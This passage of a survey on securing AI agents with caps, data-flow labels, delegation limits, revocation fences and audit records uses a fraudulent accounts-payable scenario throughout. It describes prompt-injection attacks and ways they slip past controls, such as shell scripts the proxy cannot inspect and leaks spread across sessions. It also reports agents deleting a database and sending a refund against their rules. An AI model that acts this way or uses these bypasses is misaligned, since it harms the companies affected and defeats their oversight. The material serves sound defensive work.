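A cap limits the total damage but does not prevent damage below that limit. Under the $100,000 daily cap, the accounts-payable agent could still send a stranger $95,000 on the first day. The cap should therefore be a sum the company could afford to lose.

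What the cap counts also matters. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that must make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved an alternative recipient for each payment but will allow only one change of recipient. Suppose an attacker controls the agent, and the payer decides to change the recipient of the 12-unit payment, but the payment system can't verify that decision before the money is due.

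A cap on the total paid to alternative recipients must be at least 12 to allow the intended change. The attacker can then pay the 12 units to the old recipient and all three payments of 4 to alternative recipients, so all 24 units go to the wrong people. If the system allows only one payment to an alternative recipient, the attacker can misdirect only the 12 and one 4, a total of 16. No rule can reduce that total without blocking a plan the payer approved, because changing only a 4-unit payment was also on the approved list.

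Counting changes instead of money reduced the worst-case loss by 10–17% in larger simulated batches, but by only 2.69% in a set of 760 simpler cases. If a payment can wait, holding it until the system can verify the payer's decision would eliminate this risk.

Other harm doesn't come in units. A company can cap the number of emails an agent sends, but one email to a journalist may do more damage than a thousand to customers. Pandey and colleagues tested a cumulative limit on disclosure, which worked because their calendar task included a measure of how much the agent had disclosed. Most real secrets have no such measure. A company could score each document for sensitivity and cap the total, but somebody would have to choose the scores, and two harmless documents may reveal a secret when read together.

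A single small action can also do lasting damage without using up any of a cap. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's database with one call. An accounts-payable agent spends nothing when it changes a real supplier's bank details, but the payments for that supplier's next bills will go to somebody else, even though the bills are genuine and within every limit. The useful cap on actions like these is zero unless a person approves them. If five come up in a day, reviewing them for three minutes each takes 15 minutes, and the reviewer won't have had to get through fifty other prompts first.

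## Rules that block forbidden combinations of tools and data

Caps work for harm that a company can count, but they do little to stop an agent that is allowed to read a salary spreadsheet and send email from emailing the salaries. To block that combination without banning either tool, software has to track where data came from and where it may go.

### Labels that follow the data

Taint tracking marks data by its origin or sensitivity and carries the mark to everything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts this technique to agents and notes that web browsers already use a form of it to stop data theft.

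A label usually covers both confidentiality (who may read the data) and integrity (who could have influenced it). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out the simplest version, in which data is either secret or public, and either trusted or untrusted. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind, so a summary of a secret report and a public one is secret.

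Labels can also list people. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol may read a payroll file, while Bob, Carol and Dan may read a legal memo. Only people who may read both files may read a summary of the two:

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}.

Lists of possible writers grow instead. If the same groups could edit the two files, any of the four people could have planted an instruction that affected the summary.

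Language models make labels harder to carry, because nobody can reliably tell which words in a model's input affected its output. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so everything the model writes gets the combined label of everything it has read. Before each tool call, ordinary software can then apply two rules:

- An action with consequences may go ahead only if everything that led to it is trusted.
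- A message may go out only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *R* is the set of people who would receive it and *S* is the set of people who may read the data in it.

The first rule stops planted instructions without having to recognise them. Once the agent has read an email from outside, the software refuses its next payment request, whatever the email contained. But the accounts-payable agent's job is to read invoices from outside and pay them, so in this basic form the rule would stop nearly all its work.

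Data also has to keep its label when it is stored. If the unverified account number in the sixty-payments case came from an outside invoice and the supplier database dropped its label, the number would look like trusted company data when the agent read it back. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, whatever a tool saves keeps its label, so the payments would still count as depending on untrusted information.

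### Planning without reading the email

CaMeL and Fides, both from 2025, let more work go ahead by dividing the agent in two, a design Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work and calls the tools without reading untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools.

As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a detail from an email, the second model extracts it, and the interpreter stores it in a variable tagged with its sources and permitted readers. Text planted in the email can't add a step, because the planning model never reads the email.

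The planted text could still corrupt a value. If the program asks for Bob's address, a malicious email might supply the attacker's instead. To prevent this, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy before each call. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the planted-instruction attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will reduce task completion less as models get better at planning and writing code.

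For accounts payable, the program might take the payment amount from the invoice but the bank account from the company's confirmed supplier records. The policy could allow an untrusted amount, subject to the usual caps, but block an untrusted account.

Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose its next step as it goes along. It hides a tool's result only when reading that result would tighten the label on everything the planner has read. If a user asks for a summary of three emails as a message to a colleague, the agent can proceed as follows:

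1. The planner calls the tool that reads email. Fides stores the text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the second model to summarise that variable. Fides stores the summary in another variable, which is also untrusted.
3. The planner sends the second variable to the colleague.

The planner chose the tool and the recipient without reading the emails, so an instruction planted in the emails can't change either, although the summary may still contain false information planted in them.

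Some tasks can't work this way. If a user asks the agent to complete today's to-do list, the planner needs the contents of the list. Fides can restrict the second model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, and a policy can accept that answer where it would reject free text. The accounts-payable planner could have the second model check whether an invoice matches an order. A forged invoice might produce a false "yes", but it couldn't supply a new bank account.

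Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies. Practical attacks got through when the policy checks were off, so hiding text from the planner was not enough by itself. With the checks on, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. The extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3% when the checks were off. These models are now old, but the comparison suggests that better tracking can let agents complete some of the tasks that simple labels block.

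### Combining tool policies before work starts

A company can also reject a set of tools before the agent touches any data. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, present a Microsoft system called the Dynamic Security Control Compositor. It requires a policy for each tool, with six parts:

| Part of the policy | What it records |
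|---|---|
| Controls | Entries from NIST's catalogue, each set to "allow", "restrict" or "deny" |
| Classification | The most sensitive data the tool handles: Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted |
| Transmission ban | Whether the tool's data must stay inside the organisation |
| Direction | Whether the tool sends data out, receives it, does both or works only internally |
| Zones | The parts of the network where the tool may run |
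| Time limit | The longest session in which the tool may take part |

When an agent asks for a set of tools, the Compositor combines their policies in four steps, and any step can reject the set.

1. It looks for contradictions, such as one tool whose data must stay inside and another that may operate on the public internet.
2. For each control, it takes the strictest setting that any of the tools has.
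3. It gives the whole session the highest classification of any tool, applies one tool's transmission ban to all of them, and keeps only the zones that every tool permits. It rejects the set if no zone remains, or if a tool that sends data out would join a session that has a transmission ban or is classified Confidential or above.
4. It compares the results of steps 2 and 3. If a control on data leaving the organisation is set to "deny", it rejects any session above Public that includes a tool for sending data out.

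The session then gets the shortest time limit of any tool. Every operation takes a maximum, a minimum or an intersection, so adding a tool can only tighten the combined policy or leave it unchanged. However, a new tool may prevent the session from starting.

Checking tools only in pairs can miss a conflict among three. Suppose a network has zones A, B and C. An invoice reader may run in A or B, a currency converter in B or C, and a payment tool in A or C. The reader and the converter share B, the converter and the payment tool share C, and the reader and the payment tool share A. Every pair therefore passes the check, even though no zone permits all three tools.

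Under the rules Schneider and colleagues give, step 4 can also cause this in the more permissive of the system's two modes, although they describe zones as the only part of the policy that can. An example is a Public tool that sends data out and has no "deny" control, an internal tool that handles Internal data and also has no "deny" control, and an internal tool that handles only Public data but sets a data-flow control to "deny". Any two of these tools can work together, but the three together meet the conditions for rejection.

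In clearance mode, the default, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session. Taint mode drops only that requirement. Schneider and colleagues tried both modes on a catalogue of 32 tools covered by 16 policies.

| Mode | Pairs of policies blocked | Triples of policies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 95 of 120 (79.2%) | 535 of 560 (95.5%) |
| Taint | 51 of 120 (42.5%) | 339 of 560 (60.5%) |

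These percentages measure how restrictive the system is on one catalogue, not how many attacks it would prevent, since most of the blocked combinations might never have done any harm. The percentages would be lower for a catalogue with more tools at the same classification.

The catalogue gives a better idea of how much useful work the rules prevent. In taint mode, every blocked pair includes a tool that can send data out. Clearance mode blocks another 44 pairs that work entirely inside the organisation. Reading a file is Confidential, running a shell command is Restricted, and updating a to-do list is Internal, so a coding agent in clearance mode couldn't do any two of these in one session. In either mode, it couldn't both read a file and search the web in one session. An agent can't use the email tool in the same session as any tool under another policy.

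Schneider and colleagues argue for erring this way because a company can correct a policy that blocks legitimate work but can't undo a leak. That makes sense for payroll records, but in ordinary programming, rules this strict would probably lead people to turn the system off. The paper also suggests splitting long jobs into smaller sessions, which is safe only if files left by the first session keep their labels for the next.

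The first phase also ignores the order of actions, so the Compositor rejects posting a public notice and then opening a confidential file, even though that sequence is harmless. A second phase runs while the agent works and labels the session according to the data the agent actually opens. In one demonstration, an agent reads public documents, then queries employee salaries, and the Compositor revokes the session when the agent tries to upload a file to the cloud.

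The demonstration covers only three scenarios. The first phase's rules would have prevented this session from starting, because it includes both a Confidential database tool and a tool for sending data out. The demonstration therefore illustrates what labels could do during a session, but not what the two phases would permit together. A company that could rely on its data labels might get more work done by using the second phase alone.

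### Data that carries its permitted destinations

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a set of permitted destinations to each piece of data, whereas the labels described so far mostly record how sensitive the data is. A destination can be as narrow as one folder or one web address. The system is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and checks the calls that pass through it.

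If a tool *t* combines inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the permitted destinations of *y* are

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ),

where *B*(*x*) is the set of destinations permitted for *x*, and Pass(*t*) is the most that anything produced by the tool may have. Each step can remove destinations but never add any. A chain of tools therefore can't send data anywhere that was off limits to one of its sources, provided the proxy records every source correctly.

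Suppose an agent has to prepare a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry pay figures from the web, summarises the two, and tries to email the summary to a distribution list. In simplified form:

- *B*(salaries) = {show to user}
- *B*(industry figures) = {show to user, email, post to web}
- Pass(summarise) = {show to user, email, post to web}
- *B*(summary) = {show to user}

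The proxy lets the agent show the summary to the user but blocks the email. It would allow an email containing only the industry figures if the agent hadn't already read the salaries. The proxy can't determine which parts of the model's memory went into a message, so everything the agent reads restricts where it can send whatever it writes later.

A company can make an exception with a signed token that works once, for one request and one set of source data. A manager could use it to release a summary that contains only averages.

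Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with five models on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks, running each three times. Attacks succeeded 25–68% of the time without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and 0–4.8% of the time with it. Agents using ChainCaps still completed 96–100% of the ordinary tasks. The proxy typically added 0.13 milliseconds to a call. The attack tasks were designed to concentrate on harmful combinations, so the 25–68% is not an estimate of how often agents fail in normal use.

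The results depend heavily on each tool's manifest, which records where the tool's data comes from and where the tool can send data. A separate test compared manifests of different quality.

| Who wrote the tool descriptions | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| People following a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| People taking a naive approach | 27.3% | 50% |

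Naive descriptions were worse in both respects, so a company can't assume that a badly configured system will at least be cautious. The checklist recovered most of the lost protection with little downside. When a tool lacks a proper description, ChainCaps can guess from its name and documentation whether it sends data out. In the tests, this caught every tool that did, but it also flagged many that didn't.

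The ordinary tasks in the main tests also understate how much work ChainCaps blocks. In a set of harder but harmless scenarios, it raised false alarms 45% of the time, because the permitted destinations kept shrinking as the agent read more. Resetting the restrictions at the end of each task cut this to 20%. As with the Compositor's shorter sessions, the reset is safe only if the agent keeps nothing from the previous task.

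Jiang and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks against a stand-in for Fides. On the recordings from GPT-5.1, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% and the stand-in blocked 16.1%. But the stand-in gave each value a simple sensitivity level. Fides can also use sets of permitted readers and combine them by intersection, which is almost the same rule that ChainCaps uses. The comparison therefore supports using sets of destinations rather than simple levels, but it doesn't establish that ChainCaps is better than Fides.

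### Rules on order and time

None of these labels records when things happened. A company might want to forbid payments to a supplier within 24 hours of a change to that supplier's bank details, so that somebody has time to phone the supplier. If *t* is the time of the proposed payment and *c* is the time of the last change, the system would allow the payment only if

*t* − *c* ≥ 24 hours.

Recent systems enforce similar rules on live agents. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, can require a customer-service agent to look up a customer by email before opening an order, and to confirm that the order belongs to that customer. It can also check current facts, such as whether a refund is going to the original payment method or a gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send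 it there, although its instructions forbade this. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

When the model proposes a forbidden call, Agent-C makes it generate another one. The share of runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The 100% covers only written rules, so an action that a missing rule should have blocked wouldn't lower it.

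*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which can also block calls based on earlier actions and running counts. For instance, it can require approval before a refund and limit its amount. But its rules measure time by counting the agent's actions, so "the next step" might come a second or a day later.

The bank-details rule depends on how recently the details were changed. Kekatos and colleagues used a rule language that can express similar time limits, such as requiring that a person's consent be less than 24 hours old or limiting a device to a certain number of operations in six hours. However, they only replayed recorded runs and so blocked nothing, and the recordings in the main benchmarks had no timestamps. Live enforcement shouldn't be difficult, because a payment system can store the time of each change and compare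 it with the current time.

The wording of such a rule affects whether software can enforce it. No single action breaks a rule that somebody must phone the supplier after every change, because the call could still come later. ContrAgent can represent rules like this, but it can only report a failure when the session ends. "No payment until somebody has phoned the supplier" is easier to enforce, because software can block the payment.

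It is also safer than the 24-hour rule alone. An agent that changes the bank details on Friday evening could pay on Saturday evening, before anyone in the office notices. The waiting period helps only if the change also alerts someone who will act.

### Where to put the check

A correct rule can still fail if the software applying it lacks the necessary information. If a clerk changes a supplier's bank details on a web page that the agent never uses, a monitor attached to the agent has no record of the change and will let the agent pay the new account an hour later.

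Surapani and colleagues compare six places where a company can put a check.

| Place | What the check can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | The proposed tool and its arguments | Calls that take another route avoid it |
| In the software that runs the agent | The task, earlier steps and other agents' calls | It works only within that software |
| Around each tool | The tool and its arguments | It misses hidden side effects |
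| At a gateway in front of the tools | The resource requested and the access token | It may lack the task and the origin of the request |
| Around the computer's files and network | Which files, connections and programs the agent uses | It can't judge whether an email or payment fits the task |
| In the service that carries out the action | The resource and the final operation | It often has only the identity of the credential holder |

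Generally, a check close to the model has more information about the task, while a check close to the resource is harder to bypass. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One calendar invitation contains a planted request to send the user's salary information to an outside address, and the assistant proposes an email to that address.

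A check next to the model can inspect the proposed email, but it has no record that the contents came from the invitation unless another component supplies labels. A check around the email tool can ban outside recipients, but it can't distinguish this email from one that the user asked for. The email service receives a valid token and an outside address, so it has to allow all such emails or refuse them all. The software that runs the agent can refuse this email for the right reason if it tracks where the data came from. But if another agent calls the email service directly, only the service can block the call.

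Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers. For accounts payable, the 24-hour rule belongs in the payment system, which can record every change and every payment, whoever makes them. The rule against account numbers from untrusted emails belongs in the software that runs the agent, because the payment system receives only the number. If that software sent the label with the payment request, the payment system could check it too.

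ChainCaps has this kind of blind spot. In many of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent put restricted data in a script for later use or passed it between commands in the shell. The proxy receives one request to run a command but can't track the data inside that command. Jiang and colleagues conclude that stopping these attacks requires monitoring in the operating system or the network. A company could also deny the agent a shell, but that would make the agent much less useful for programming.

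### Leaks without copied data

A well-placed check with accurate labels can still miss a leak if the agent copies no data, as when the calendar assistant's choice of slot depended on a hidden job interview. No monitor limited to a single run can reliably catch such a leak.

Costa and colleagues deliberately exclude such implicit flows from Fides's guarantees. Fides can stop an agent from copying secret data into a public message, but not from choosing its actions in a way that reveals something about the data. Preventing that too would essentially mean banning every action with a publicly visible effect once the agent had read anything secret.

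Labels also can't account for what someone can infer by combining sources. A combined label is only as strict as the labels it is built from, so a summary of two Public documents is labelled Public even if together they reveal a secret. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that works out a private relationship from a calendar, location data, emails and contacts, none of which discloses it alone. They rated ten families of controls on whether each limits such accumulation to what the task needs, and none scored better than "partial".

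If the company knows in advance that two documents are dangerous together, it can write a rule for them. A list of planned office closures and a list of staff by office might each be harmless, but together they reveal who is about to lose a job. The software could treat any session that has opened both lists as Confidential and block its outgoing messages. But somebody has to think of each pair first, and 1,000 documents form 499,500 pairs.

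## Passing authority to other agents and taking it back

An agent that hands part of a job to another agent usually sends it instructions and a credential. The second agent wasn't involved when the job was approved, so it receives only the parts of the approval that the first agent passes on. Limits can be lost in the handoff, and a company that later withdraws the approval has to reach every agent and service that received any part of it.

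### A $263 ticket on a $250 budget

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, study the difference between what a principal means to authorise and what an agent ends up doing. In their example, Alice wants an economy flight from New York to Boston the next morning for less than $250, and leaves the booking to an agent. The result can depart from what she meant for three reasons:

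- Her instruction may be incomplete. It doesn't settle whether the $250 includes taxes, or what the agent should do if no flight qualifies.
- The agent may mistake outside material for an instruction. If the booking site recommends business class for $40 more, the agent may treat the advertisement as Alice's preference.
- Several agents may share the work, each obeying only some of her limits.

The last of these can happen without anything going visibly wrong:

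1. A planning agent chooses an 8 am departure, which meets the time limit.
2. A ranking agent picks an economy ticket listed at $235, which meets the limit on class.
3. A booking service adds $28 in taxes and seat fees. It checks that a seat is available and that the payment goes through, but it doesn't check the budget.

Alice pays $235 + $28 = $263, because no step compared the final total with $250.

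Wu and colleagues recommend checks throughout the work. Before starting, the system should look for anything the instruction leaves unsettled. It should compare every action with the authorised limits and record whether each new piece of information came from the principal, keeping that record when it saves the information. When one agent passes work to another, the system should check that the pieces still comply when put back together.

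That last check would have missed Alice's problem, because the price was still $235 when the ranking agent passed the ticket on. A check just before payment would have caught it only if the booking service had received the $250 limit with the ticket.

The right fix depends on the cause. If the agents had read $250 as a limit on the listed fare, Alice would still have paid $263, but sending that limit to the booking service would not have helped; somebody would have had to ask her what she meant. Wu and colleagues therefore want developers to trace failures to their causes. Their position paper includes no experiments, and these two causes could be hard to tell apart in a real log.

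### What a delegated token records

Companies can pass authority on more formally with OAuth token exchange, a standard that lets a program trade one token for another that it can use on somebody's behalf. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) explains that the new token can list the chain of parties acting for one another and restrict who may act for whom. At the accounts-payable company, a token could record that the payments agent is acting for the invoice agent, which is acting for a manager.

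This helps an investigator afterwards, but recording a chain doesn't reduce anyone's authority. Each agent should receive no more than the agent above it has, or an agent could escape its own limits by delegating. Muruaga describes a scope as four sets: the resources *R*, types of action *A* and classes of data *D* that an agent may use, and the combinations of actions *X* that it may not. When one agent delegates to another, the new scope combines the first agent's scope with the limits of the second agent's role:

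*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

Permissions can only shrink along the chain, and prohibitions can only accumulate.

Giving each agent fewer permissions doesn't by itself limit what several agents can do together. Suppose an agent is allowed to read salaries and send email. It starts one helper that can only read salaries and another that can only send email. Each helper's token correctly grants less authority than the original agent has, but the first helper can pass the salaries to the second, which can email them to an outsider. Together, the helpers still have all the original agent's authority. Preventing this requires the prohibitions in *X* and a record of what both helpers have done.

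### One record for the whole chain

Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain, keeps such a record for each session. The record contains each agent's scope, the actions agents have already taken, the declared task, and budgets for things like irreversible actions, computing cost and the length of the chain. A gateway outside the models holds the record and checks every tool call against it.

In the salary example, the company would forbid any session from both reading confidential data and sending messages outside. The first helper's reading of the salary file goes into the session's record, so the gateway blocks the second helper's email, even though the second helper never opened the file. The company can also forbid longer sequences in which any two of the actions would be allowed together, such as reading a secret, writing a copy and then sending the copy internally.

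Muruaga proves that the pair rule is sound. The theorem assumes that every prohibited outcome requires some particular pair of action types, and that the company's list includes at least one such pair for each outcome. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a series of permitted actions did produce a prohibited outcome. It would have to include both actions of a listed pair.
2. When the gateway checked the later of those two actions, the earlier one was already in the record.
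3. The gateway would therefore have refused the later action, so the series could not have happened.

The gateway must also handle requests one at a time. Otherwise two helpers could each perform half of a forbidden pair at the same moment, much as the ten purchasing agents overspent one balance. The list must stay fixed during the session, too.

Most of the difficulty is in writing the list of forbidden combinations. The system drops a forbidden pair if the declared task explicitly authorises both types of action. An accounts-payable task that covers both adding suppliers and paying them would therefore cancel a rule against doing both. This exemption doesn't apply to longer sequences. A pair rule also can't count repeated actions, so the budget for irreversible actions would have to stop a run of sixty payments of the same type.

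A second theorem is about how much damage a compromised agent can do. The company gives each resource a damage score, and each agent inherits the damage budget already used by the agents above it. Muruaga proves that no agent can then reach more resources than the agent above it. The theorem compares agents in a single chain of delegation, so it doesn't limit the total damage from two helpers working side by side.

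Muruaga tested the system on existing collections of attacks. For InjecAgent's planted-instruction attacks, Muruaga checked whether the rules would block the attacker's tool, without running a model. In the AgentDojo tests, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, to imitate a model under an attacker's control.

| Attacks | Succeeded without the system | Succeeded with it |
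|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The system does well against attacks that need a combination of actions, but much worse against a single harmful action within the agent's scope. It also depends on a complete list of pairs and accurate labels. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of InjecAgent's data thefts succeeded. In another collection, Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because two tools for exporting data were labelled "write" rather than as tools that send data outside.

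The share of ordinary tasks that agents completed under attack fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions.

Muruaga also compared the system with Progent, which applies rules to individual tools. With handwritten rules, Progent stopped every attack in the AgentDojo tests available for the comparison, and agents completed about as many tasks. These tests therefore don't show that a company needs rules about combinations. The evidence on long chains comes mainly from 99 scenarios that Muruaga, an independent researcher, devised. The chains had two to eight steps, and the system gave the expected answer in every scenario.

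One of Muruaga's own attacks did get through. In it, an agent read a secret in one session and sent it in another.

### Requirements for a chain of agents

Tallam (2026) argues in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that these problems would remain even if nobody could trick an agent with planted text. A company would still have to decide how much authority each agent inherits, whether a person may see the combined result of several permitted searches, and what happens if a permission changes during the work.

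In Tallam's example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could affect a company's valuation. The retrieval agent can open the deal documents but not a restricted memo about another liability. Leaving out the memo respects the permissions, but the analyst could make a bad decision if the summary looks complete.

Tallam also reports three failures on one commercial platform, none of which involved an attacker. In one, the software failed to tie a user's session to a particular workspace, so it fell back to wider access and continued. In another, it reported that a user had entered a workspace when it had not applied the workspace's limits. In the third, agent software could present valid credentials although nobody had verified how it was built. The engineers fixed the first two by making the request fail whenever the software did not apply the limits. Three cases from one platform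 can't show how common such faults are, but they are a reason to test what happens to an agent's authority when a handoff goes wrong.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, offer a way to check delegated access without rewriting a company's existing permissions. Their system stores people, agents, delegations and resources as a graph. An agent may open a document only if three conditions hold:

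- Some person has permission to open it.
- An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent.
- The agent has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the document belongs.

A delegation can expire, apply only under certain conditions, or forbid the agent from delegating further. If Alice lets a planning agent use a document reader, and a document contains instructions to publish some code, the document reader can't follow them without a delegation for the code repository.

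Tallam lists seven requirements for any such system. The two designs meet them to different degrees.

| Tallam's requirement | Muruaga | Ibrahim and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own identity and limited permissions | Yes | Yes |
| Delegation is explicit, limited and open to audit | Yes | Yes |
| A check every time an agent retrieves data | At a gateway | At each controlled access |
| Rules on which resources may be combined | Forbidden combinations of action types | Not part of the access rule |
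| One self-contained record of the whole job | A linked log of permitted actions | A graph of current delegations |
| A deliberate choice of when authority must be valid | At each action | At each access |
| A way to find every result derived from an improper access | The log covers actions, not derived data | Not part of the access rule |

Ibrahim and Li prove that no agent gets access unless all three of their conditions hold. But the conditions don't require the agent to be working for the person who has permission. Suppose Alice and Bob share an agent, and only Alice may read a certain file. The agent can pass the check for that file while working for Bob, if its session covers the right part of the organisation. This is Hardy's compiler problem: the agent has authority from two sources, and nothing records which one it is using. A company could avoid this by giving each person a separate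 agent identity.

In tests on synthetic data with up to 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. Checks took up to 2.2 times as long on average with the agent rules as without them, because some checks in the largest graphs were much slower.

### Why cancelling a credential leaves work running

If an administrator removes a delegation from Ibrahim and Li's graph and no other chain of delegations supports the agent's access, the agent fails its next check, but any work that needs no further check continues.

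Some tokens also remain valid until they expire. Tallam cites an analysis by Vladyslav Parakhin, which found that the number of unauthorised actions after a withdrawal can grow with

speed of the agent × lifetime of the token.

If the accounts-payable agent makes one payment every ten seconds and its token has ten minutes left, the agent can make 60 more payments. A token that needs renewal after every five actions would allow at most five, however fast the agent worked. According to Tallam, Parakhin's method reduced unauthorised operations 120-fold.

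Even immediate revocation may not stop a task. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines the signals that people commonly take as proof that a task has stopped.

| Signal | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service accepts a cancellation | The service has accepted or attempted it | The work or its sub-tasks may still finish |
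| The agent's program exits | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, queued jobs and scheduled triggers may run |
| The issuer revokes a token | The issuer no longer honours that token | Other tokens derived from it, or work already accepted, may still take effect |
| One service reports no work left | That service has closed its known work | A message may be on its way from another service |

Suppose a manager notices the fraud at the 20th of the 60 payments, when the agent has already queued the other 40. She cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the agent's program has exited. All three steps succeed, but the payment system can still send the queued payments, worth $380,000.

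Shutting down the whole payment system would stop those payments, but also everyone else's. A shared service may be working for several people at once, so the company needs to end one person's authority without ending the others'.

### When a task has truly stopped

Zhu and Wang define the point at which a particular grant of authority can no longer cause anything new. It requires five things:

1. A permanent record has retired the grant, so nobody can issue or extend authority under it.
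2. Every service that could carry out an action has put up a fence, a rule that rejects any later attempt relying on the retired grant.
3. Every relevant action that a service accepted before its fence went up has a receipt, and can't lead to further actions.
4. Every remaining job, token and scheduled trigger has ended, lost its power to act, or moved to another valid grant.
5. Every message already travelling between services has reached a known job, met a fence or expired.

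If the manager retires the grant at 10:00:00 but the payment system's fence doesn't go up until 10:00:30, the system might accept two more payments in between. The shutdown can still be complete, as long as the system produces a receipt for each. The company loses another $19,000, but it knows which payments to try to recover.

Moving a job to another grant requires a new decision as well as a new label. Suppose two managers approved the same invoice, and the company withdraws the first manager's approval. If either approval was sufficient, the system can record a switch to the second and let the payment continue, but if the payment needed both, it has to stop.

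Zhu and Wang's system reports one of three results: stopped, not stopped, or unknown. The result is "not stopped" if a known job could still act, and "unknown" if a reply is missing, however long the company waits. "Stopped" doesn't mean that earlier actions, such as an email sent before the fence, have been reversed.

They tested a version on one computer, with local stand-ins for outside services. In the most informative tests, a program scheduled an action and then received a cancellation. The action still took effect in both tests that used cancellation alone, and in the one test that retired the grant without putting up a fence. The service rejected the action in both tests with a fence. The program had scheduled its action before the cancellation every time, so the difference came from the fence and not from the timing. The fence also held when the system restarted and when another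 program tried to act on an out-of-date copy of the records.

All 17 cases in the full set gave the result that Zhu and Wang expected. A separately written checker gave the same results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately altered. This is good evidence that the software follows its design, but the cases are few and involve no real bank, cloud provider or agent service. They don't show how often cancelled tasks keep running in practice. Zhu and Wang cite another study, *Stop Means Stop*, which found that in some agent frameworks work continued after a cancellation or a timeout.

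Real services would have to cooperate, because if a bank can neither refuse a queued payment nor confirm what happened to it, the payment's status stays "unknown". The guarantee also covers only the services on a list that the company fixes when the shutdown begins. If the accounts-payable agent had found a second bank token in an unrelated file, as the PocketOS agent reportedly found a Railway token, nobody would have fenced that route.

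## Detecting unapproved outcomes and limiting the damage

A company can restrict only the known routes to an unapproved outcome. If an agent uses another route, the company will find out from the effects, and must then work out which agent caused them and on whose instructions.

### What the record has to contain

Suppose an agent works under an accountant's login, and a supplier's bank details change. The log contains her name, the supplier number and the time. The entry would be the same whether she made the change herself, told the agent to make it, or asked for something else and never knew about the change. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi firm explores security concerns* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent opens a database, changes a file and calls another system, all with an employee's credentials.

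*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, describes companies repeating an old mistake by letting agents use people's personal or work credentials. This common practice makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for a transaction. The problem is worst where a company must be able to prove who did something, as with payments and health records. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it.

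The post also warns against long-lived keys and tokens, because they usually work for anyone who gets hold of them. NIST recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and mentions an extension that ties a token to its holder's secret key, so a thief can't use the token without that key. It acknowledges that shops and other consumer services have a harder problem, since they don't control their customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from a customer.

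This advice draws on public comments and discussions with industry, without test results. NIST followed it in October with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), one requires a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards don't yet fully meet all ten.

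A separate identity establishes which agent acted, but an investigator also needs to know why the system allowed the action and what influenced it. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine recommends recording the version of the policy, any human approval and the source of important inputs. A useful entry for payment number 37 might look like this:

| What the entry records | Payment number 37 |
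|---|---|
| Agent and run | The accounts-payable agent, run 5521 |
| Person and approval | The finance manager, "clear the backlog by Friday" |
| Exact action | Pay $9,500 to one numbered bank account for invoice 37 |
| Decision | Allowed under version 12 of the payment rules |
| Source of the bank account | An email from outside the company |
| Result | The bank's confirmation, and a running total of $351,500 for this supplier |
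| Link to the previous entry | The hash of the entry for payment 36 |

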